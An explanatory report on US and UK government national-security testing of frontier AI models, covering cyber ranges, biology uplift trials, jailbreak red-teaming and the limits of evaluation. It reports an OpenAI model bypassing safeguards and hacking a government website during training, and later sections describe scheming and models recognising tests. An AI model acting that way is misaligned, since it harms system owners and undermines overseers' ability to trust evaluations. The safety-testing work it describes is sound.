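# Government national-security testing of AI models and its place in AI governance

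## What is national-security testing of AI models, and who carries it out?

In national-security testing of AI models, government bodies examine the most capable models for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, chiefly breaking into computer systems and helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two bodies lead this work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister. Neither is a regulator, and developers submit their models by voluntary agreement, often before releasing them to the public.

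The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The text below calls it CAISI throughout.

### What a tester asks of a new model

The models tested are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters, which a developer sets by training the program on vast quantities of text and other data. This training does not give the developer a list of what the finished model can do. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (November 2023), ministers justified testing partly on these grounds, saying that powerful new models were due within the next year and that nobody could be sure of fully understanding their capabilities. A capability is anything a sufficiently skilled person can get a model to do, whether or not the developer intended it.

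A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable in existence at the time. Under the definition in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), frontier models match or exceed "the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This threshold rises as models improve, so the models officials had in mind in 2023 no longer qualify.

Testers mainly ask what a hostile person could do with such a model that he could not do without it. Evaluators call this difference uplift. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, from October 2026, uses the term for the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. A stricter measure counts only help beyond what the user could also get elsewhere, including from search engines and textbooks. A model that can recite a chemistry textbook gives a novice plenty of uplift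 by the looser measure but hardly any by the stricter one.

DualChem, a test described by FedScoop, consists of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISI. The questions are deliberately ambiguous. For example, someone who asks how to synthesise a protein may want to make a beneficial material or a harmful one. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly, with the best model reaching about 67%. The models tended to answer even questions they had classed as dual-use, meaning useful for good or for harm, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. These are Scale's own figures, and a correct answer on the test is far from enough to build a weapon.

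DualChem's accuracy score measures a model's capability, while the model's readiness to answer reflects its safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving dangerous help. These are refusals that the developer has trained into the model, filters on its inputs and outputs, and checks on who holds an account. A very capable model may be well guarded and a mediocre one not guarded at all, so reporting only one of the two results tells a policymaker rather little.

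Testing before release, or pre-deployment evaluation, attracts much of the interest because some releases cannot be reversed. If a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can still add a filter or cut off a customer after release. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run or alter it and nobody can recall it. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* records that CAISI has assessed the model, but its findings cannot undo the release.

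Cyber ability means finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. Defenders can use the same skill to repair flaws, but they can have little time to do so before attackers strike. On 22 October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. In biology and chemistry, the worry is that a model could guide an untrained person through steps that used to require an expert. Radiological and nuclear weapons raise a similar worry, though the materials for them are scarce as well as the knowledge.

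Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot readily stop it. This can happen without a hostile user. AFP also reported that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. The incident happened during training, before the model was finished. CAISI's mission statement lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" it should focus on, but does not mention loss of control. CAISI has nonetheless addressed the subject in guidance on how to prepare for and respond to incidents in the training and evaluation of models.

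### Why a government does the asking

A company can hire chemists and professional hackers, but hiring them does not give it the state's secret knowledge. Intelligence agencies know something about which hostile groups are trying to build what, and where those groups are stuck. A tester with that knowledge can tell which kinds of help from a model would matter. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, because a tester can't judge whether a model's answer about them is right without knowing the right answer, which governments keep classified. The tester also needs computers on which to put secret questions to a model without revealing them.

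In the United States, the people with this knowledge work in many places, including the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Jessica Baweja, a psychologist at one of them, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, said in a December 2024 article about the laboratory's role that experts like her colleagues could help determine whether a model presented risks to the public and whether people could use it for harmful activities (PNNL, 2024). UK AISI similarly draws on the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's science arm.

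Companies' incentives are another reason for government testing. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* argues that developers rushing to build highly capable systems can do too little to protect against real risks, and that a government role in assessing those risks is therefore urgent. A conflict of interest does not prove that a company's tests are wrong, but it gives outsiders reason to want a second opinion from a tester with no product to sell.

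Governments also test AI models to keep themselves informed. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, set it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. American officials say one benefit of the testing agreements is a clear view of the state of international AI competition, and CAISI's mission includes evaluating adversaries' systems, including for hidden backdoors and foreign influence. Some of this testing is therefore closer to intelligence-gathering than to product safety.

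### Three activities that resemble it

Developers test their own models for dangerous capabilities and use the results in their release decisions. They can test at any stage of training and know how they built the model, advantages that no outsider has. Government testing supplements the developers' own. British guidance from 2023 describes outside evaluation as a way to help verify a developer's safety claims. This is a fair description, because outsiders examine the same model with different knowledge and interests.

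An audit examines whether a company followed its safety policy, kept proper records and fixed the faults it found. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed in September 2026, relies mainly on this kind of oversight. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), the companies are to keep internal monitoring teams, commission independent external assessments and create board committees that receive the audit reports. The accord is voluntary, and the companies choose the assessors. The result of such an audit depends on whether a company followed its procedures, so it does not show whether the company's model is dangerous.

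Armed forces test AI as customers, to find out whether a system will serve their needs. According to *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), American defence frameworks require a system to be reliable, so that it dependably does its job, and governable, so that its operators can switch it off when it misbehaves. A model could meet both requirements and still be of great help to someone else who wants to build a bomb.

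CAISI's testing of AI models resembles federal crash testing of cars, but CAISI has less authority. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from November 2026, describes how federal researchers run cars with dummies inside them into walls, share the data with the public and prescribe national standards. CAISI can help industry write voluntary standards, but it cannot prescribe binding ones. It also needs a developer's consent to get early access to a model, while crash tests do not depend on the carmaker's consent in this way.

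### The two institutes since 2023

The British institute grew out of a temporary body, the Frontier AI Taskforce. The prime minister announced a permanent institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a parliamentary committee from Donelan (2023), then the technology secretary. The institute launched a week later at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the government called it the first state-backed organisation to focus on advanced AI safety for the public interest. Its first task was to set up ways of testing new models before their release. The US AI Safety Institute came out of President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

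American testing is based on separate memorandums of understanding that the U.S. AI Safety Institute signed with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, work with the companies on research into evaluating and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. The memorandums are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The two institutes later ran a joint pre-deployment evaluation, which NIST lists among its announcements.

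In 2025 both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Peter Kyle, Donelan's Labour successor, announced the UK institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, in Munich on 14 February. In a release titled *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, his ministry, DSIT, directed the institute towards chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change.

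Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, was blunter when he turned the American institute into CAISI that June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation in the guise of national security. He made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the federal government and told it to reach voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. He also told it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Looking for dangers in a company's product can conflict with speaking up for the company abroad, and it was reasonable to wonder which job would take priority.

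Testing continued over the following year. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI had been expected to turn from safety to acceleration, but kept evaluating models, including those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated terms. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, this brought the number of laboratories giving the US government early access to five. A month later, Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary and partly classified process for assessing frontier models' cyber abilities.

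NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the fullest official account of what the May 2026 agreements involve. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that remained unreleased. Because the agreements cover assessments both before and after release, and NIST did not break down the total or name the models, the figure does not show how many models the government tested before their public release.

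NIST added that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need these versions because a refusal doesn't show whether a model has a dangerous capability. A model that refuses to explain how to attack a power station may be unable to do so, or may explain it when prompted differently. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. CAISI's mission gives it the lead only in unclassified evaluations, so the classified work presumably relies on other agencies.

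CAISSI's renaming in autumn 2026 changed less than the 2025 renaming did. In September, Trump signed an order directing the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, gives the new term the old term's legal definition. CAISSI's title does not refer to what researchers call "superintelligence", a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every domain. Its published mission is almost identical to the 2025 text, with the new term substituted.

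In July 2026 the British government scrapped its science and technology ministry and moved responsibility for UK AISI, which kept its name, to the Cabinet Office, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported. The institute's mission is now to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute*. It measures those risks and also develops and tests ways to reduce them. Developers give it access to models voluntarily, as they do CAISI, but its access is less secure because Britain has no major developer of its own. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This followed reports, recounted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest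 AI models, minister says*, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Narayan was confident of continued access but conceded that a country reliant on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### From the whole of government to the whole of society

CAISI draws on other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the US AI Safety Institute founded on 20 November 2024 and CAISI still convenes. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members were the Department of Defense with its National Security Agency, the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security with its cybersecurity agency, and the National Institutes of Health.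 By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. Members develop tests and assess risks together, and they hold red-teaming exercises, in which experts play the attacker. Besides the usual dangers, their remit covers critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

NIST accurately calls this a whole-of-government approach, because public agencies pool what they know and no one else takes part. A whole-of-society approach also gives defined roles to others, including developers, operators of hospitals and power grids, independent evaluators, courts, civil society and the public. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that Narayan argued for a "whole-society approach" to resilience in a speech of 12 October 2026. Accompanying measures included more use of AI to strengthen cyber defences. Two pilots had already helped find and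 fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems, and such repairs make systems safer against every model, including those no government has tested.

Three years ago the institutes were only a promise made at a summit, and they now have early access to most of the leading American models. But national-security testing is still limited as a way of governing AI. The institutes cannot compel a developer to submit a model, and their findings protect nobody until someone with power over the model, or over whatever it might be used to attack, acts on them.

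## How is a model tested, from access to finding?

An evaluation begins with a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and by which steps. For a cyber test, the threat might be a criminal group that already has a foothold in a company's network and wants the contents of a protected database. For a biological test, it might be a person with no laboratory training who wants to produce a virus. The testers choose tasks that represent these steps, obtain the model, get it to perform as well as it can and compare the results with what people achieve. They attack the model's safeguards separately. Then they report to the developer, who may fix the faults and submit the model for another round of testing.

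### Turning a threat into tasks

Any choice of test tasks leaves some things out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI models help novices make a virus in a laboratory. They divided the work into separate tasks and used a common research virus in place of a dangerous one. Because they also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, the study could not show whether a novice could buy the materials or set up the laboratory, which a real attacker would also have to do.

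The simplest tasks are written questions, such as the 600 in DualChem, Scale AI's chemistry test. They measure what a model knows, and they are cheap to run and easy to mark, so testers can repeat them on every new model. By December 2025, UK AISI had found models outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But a high score is weak evidence of danger. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write such questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer.

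In an agent task, testers connect the model to a program, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands on a computer, read the output and decide what to do next. Many cyber agent tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a small system to retrieve a hidden "flag". For a comparison in July 2026, UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow cyber tasks. The easiest would suit a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest need deep expertise. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at that level, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Agent tasks are closer to real harm than questions are, because an attacker wants a working break-in, but each of these tasks tests only a few skills in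 isolation.

A cyber range is a network built to imitate an organisation's real systems. The model gets a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and has to work out a long series of steps by itself. Ranges come closer to a real intrusion than other automated tests because they measure whether a model can sustain an attack. They are slow to build, and UK AISI had only two in May 2026. Testers also have to check the ranges themselves. In one exercise, UK AISI compared a new range with an existing one using a total of 122 runs across seven models.

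### Access and elicitation

What testers can learn depends on the access the developer gives them. With an ordinary customer account, they can only test the product as sold. UK AISI received much more access for the work it began in May 2025 on OpenAI's biological safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company supplied "helpful-only" models, from which it had removed certain safeguards, along with unreleased prototypes of its protective systems and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. The testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others in isolation.

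Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it, and testers may receive one before training is finished. UK AISI's first results for Mythos Preview came from one checkpoint, and a later checkpoint did better. A finding therefore applies to a particular version of a model under particular conditions. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports Narayan as saying that the US and British governments have worked to preserve UK AISI's access to models before release since the White House's request to hold new models back from Britain.

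A model without safeguards may still perform below its best. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, time and extra training to get it to perform as well as it can. Much of this depends on how much text the model is allowed to process. That text is measured in tokens, fragments of a few characters each, and testers usually cap the number a model may use. UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its narrow tasks and up to 100 million on its ranges. Under the lower cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest narrow tasks. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026. A tester who stopped at 2.5 million tokens could have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't solve the sixth task reliably.

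UK AISI keeps the cap because success rates without it are too high to compare models. It also uses a simple scaffold, which lowers scores further. Both choices are sensible for tracking progress over time, but results with the larger budget better indicate what a determined attacker could do, because an attacker has no reason to stop at the testers' cap.

### Measuring models against people

A success rate means little without knowing how hard the tasks are. UK AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its narrow tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It can then express a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a task can be, measured in expert working time, for the model to complete it with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability under the 2.5-million-token cap. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that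 the horizon of the leading models had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was eight months.

The measure has begun to fail for the most capable models. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, UK AISI has few human timings for them, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. When a model passes every task, testers learn only a lower bound on its ability. The time a task takes a human is also an inexact guide to how difficult it is for a model. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 took just over ten minutes on a task that could take a human expert about 12 hours. Models also struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.

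### The simulated attack on a company

UK AISI built a range called The Last Ones to test whether a model could carry out an attack from beginning to end. The range simulates a company with about 20 machines on four subnets, or sections of its network, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The model starts with access to the network and has to extract data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

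*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 32 steps form nine milestones and that testers score each run by how far it gets, so even a failed attack yields information. The model works through a standard scaffold with a set of security tools. A long run produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the scaffold condenses earlier work as the run continues.

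In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. UK AISI reported in May that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

It is tempting to conclude that the newer checkpoint was twice as good as the first, but ten attempts are too few to support this. A model that really succeeds 45% of the time could easily finish three times in one set of ten and six times in another. A confidence interval shows the range of underlying success rates that fit a result reasonably well. Statisticians often use the Wilson interval for small samples. If *n* is the number of attempts, *p* the proportion that succeeded and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

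[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 successes in 10, the formula gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it gives 0.572 ± 0.260, or about 31% to 83%. Any success rate between 31% and 60% fits both results. Two intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so comparing the results directly is also useful. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, two equally capable checkpoints would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time.

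Results on UK AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, are better evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved. The range simulates an attack on an organisation that runs industrial equipment. The first checkpoint got stuck in the office-computing part of the network and never finished. The newer one finished in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

Nobody was defending either range, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore kept its April conclusion modest, saying that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access.

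By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was close to completing The Last Ones on average, and UK AISI needed harder tests. One of them, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* says the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted attack route. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes UK AISI as saying on 1 December 2026 that the test took five months to build and was "solved the first time we used it".

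GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and that an infrastructure fault cut short one more. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | Range | Completed attacks | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
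| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

Small samples are enough to tell the models apart when their results differ this much. If GPT-5.6 Sol had made only five attempts and failed them all, the top of its interval would still be about 43%, well below the bottom of either Astra model's interval.

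It is harder to judge what the result means for a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists UK AISI's caveats. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff. It also lacked one of Windows' usual defences, and its software updates dated from before September 2026. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. Unlike most organisations, the simulated company had no cloud services or real users.

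UK AISI called its estimate of the models' abilities "a floor, not a ceiling", and better scaffolds, larger budgets or human help could raise the scores. But the estimate is a floor only for that network, and the models could do worse against a company whose staff are watching for intruders. Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at the National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Still, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees.

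Money would not be much of an obstacle. A typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, so the figure of just over five hours in some press reports is presumably for that model's fastest run.

### Trials with human participants

A model can attack a computer network by itself, but making a biological weapon still requires a lot of manual work. A human uplift trial measures what people achieve with a model's help by randomly assigning volunteers to work with or without AI and comparing the two groups. The trial gives more direct evidence about harm than a question set does, but it takes months, and researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a real weapon.

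Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory for Active Site, a non-governmental research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked through 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models, but nobody taught them laboratory technique beyond safety or told them which materials to choose. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the research virus. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

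Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference of one person is not evidence that the models hindered anyone, and the trial found no significant benefit from them on the main outcome.

The other results were somewhat more favourable to the models. In the group with AI, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without it, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers monitored. In an analysis devised after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. In December 2025 the British government had said that models were helping non-experts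 with laboratory work they could not do before. The trial's results give some support to that claim for individual steps, but hardly any for the whole sequence.

The trial left considerable uncertainty about whether even the AI models it tested help novices. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. The 95% confidence interval for the main comparison runs from a fall of about three-quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold rise.

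The study is even weaker evidence about later models. Most sessions took place before GPT-5 became available in August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Some of the participants' difficulties came from errors that a better model might not make. For example, when they asked for help with assembling DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Users may also get better at using the models. Of the participants with AI, 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine, although a photograph of their cells is an obvious thing to ask about. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

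Some of the obstacles might remain even with a better model. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching somebody do it. If poor manual skill is the main barrier, improved written advice will be of limited help. Repeating the trial with current models would test this, but the results would also date quickly. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after their last session.

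Trials done entirely on computers have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which novices worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities. The two trials are compatible, because a person can solve a problem on paper and still fail at the experiment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise finds that uplift may be considerably greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. It also cites evidence that current frontier models can accurately guide a user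 through recovering a live virus, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on results from 2025.

Developers run smaller trials of their own. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese open-weight model, by having novices use the models to write plans for reconstructing a virus. The comparison was meant to show how much risk Beam's release would add beyond that of models already available. Reflection marked the plans against 14 criteria but did not test them in a laboratory, and it acknowledged that the results were not statistically significant. Its laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage. Until someone publishes such a trial, there will be little laboratory evidence on the newest models.

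### Attacking the safeguards

A model that can do something dangerous with its safeguards removed may be fairly safe in the version that customers use. To find out, experts attack the safeguards. They look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to break its safety rules, and especially for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. One useful measure is how long the experts need to find a jailbreak. In December 2025 the British government reported that this time had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. UK AISI's testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they had tested.

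Another measure is the share of attacks that a model refuses. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company ran these tests itself, and the score depends on which attacks it included. Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting through at least once in eight attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer that notices them can close the account, so monitoring matters as much as the model's refusals.

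These tests are directly relevant to misuse of models that stay on a developer's servers. They offer much less reassurance about an open-weight model, because a user can strip out its safeguards. Even hosted models may do little to block ordinary questions. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining dual-use information. Much of that information has legitimate uses, so the figure does not show that nine in ten people could get help with a weapon.

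### From a flaw to a fix

In July 2025 CAISI's experts examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI had given them early access, which helped them understand how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown security flaws. At first they believed that an attacker could not exploit either one because of OpenAI's other protections. After further analysis, they got past those protections by combining the flaws with a weakness in the AI agent itself, in an attack that worked about half the time.

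Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. This account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works. Still, the case is a clear example of government testers finding an important problem that the developer had missed. Because they found it after release, the case supports continued testing more than it supports delaying a release until testing is finished.

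UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. The British testers attacked a prototype of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers tried again. They submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of the flaws they found had let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation. OpenAI responded to some reports by changing the product, and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or by retraining the filters that detect dangerous content.

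By the end of this work, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many warnings, which would probably have got a real attacker banned. OpenAI had also let the testers see the monitors' reasoning and turned off account bans for them, advantages that an outsider would lack. This helped them find faults faster, but it also means their success rate overstates what an ordinary criminal could have managed.

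A developer does not have to make these repairs. NIST describes the product improvements that result from CAISI's agreements as voluntary. When a developer does make repairs, somebody has to check that they last. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing to make sure they no longer worked, then searched for new ones.

A newer model can be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation from November 2026, which reported that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI adjusted the point at which the models refuse high-risk requests, but Mowshowitz reads this as only a partial fix. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, which makes any result harder to interpret, including a successful retest.

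## What can the tests not show?

Breaking into a test network proves that a model can do so under the conditions the testers set, but a failure shows only that it could not do so with the prompts, tools, budget and number of attempts they allowed. Several limits of national-security testing follow from this difference. There are also practical limits, including that tests have begun to cause real break-ins.

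### Why a failed attempt proves so little

A model can fail every test by chance even if it is capable of the attack. If it has a 5% chance of completing an attack and its attempts are independent, it will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. An attacker who runs it 50 times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra costs $168, so 50 attempts at that price would cost about $8,400.

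More attempts won't help testers who are using the wrong method. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a new technique for using more computing power on each answer. It brought Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, level with o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. Even careful testers would have underestimated the small model before this technique existed. Goemans and colleagues call this elicitation failure, and they expect it to get worse as people find more ways to improve finished models.

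One reply is that testers don't need to find a model's absolute limit, only what a person with given resources could get out of it in a given time. If the threat is a criminal gang with $10,000 and a month to spare, the failure of skilled testers with a bigger budget is useful evidence that the gang would fail too, but it is no evidence about a foreign intelligence service. Even with this narrower question, Goemans and colleagues doubt that a developer can foresee everything people will do with its model.

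Evaluators also use evidence from outside the test. METR, an independent American evaluator, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes at 50% reliability, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, partly because this estimate fitted the existing trend and partly because METR knew of no risky change in the model's design or training. This argument is stronger than one based only on a model failing a test, but it depends on the trend being reliable, and UK AISI's estimate of the trend in cyber ability changed sharply within three months.

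### Models that recognise a test

A test result can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported on training designed to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), the training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

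The simplest way to measure recognition is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks about a test, and the rates vary a lot. Claude Opus 4.7 made such remarks in roughly 9% of transcripts in one evaluation of whether it behaves as its developer intends. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models stayed below 5% in every condition. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models directing simulated robots, models suspected a test in 19% of hazardous tasks that called for a single answer, and in 6% when they controlled the robot continuously. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the figures cover only tasks for which the researchers could read the reasoning.

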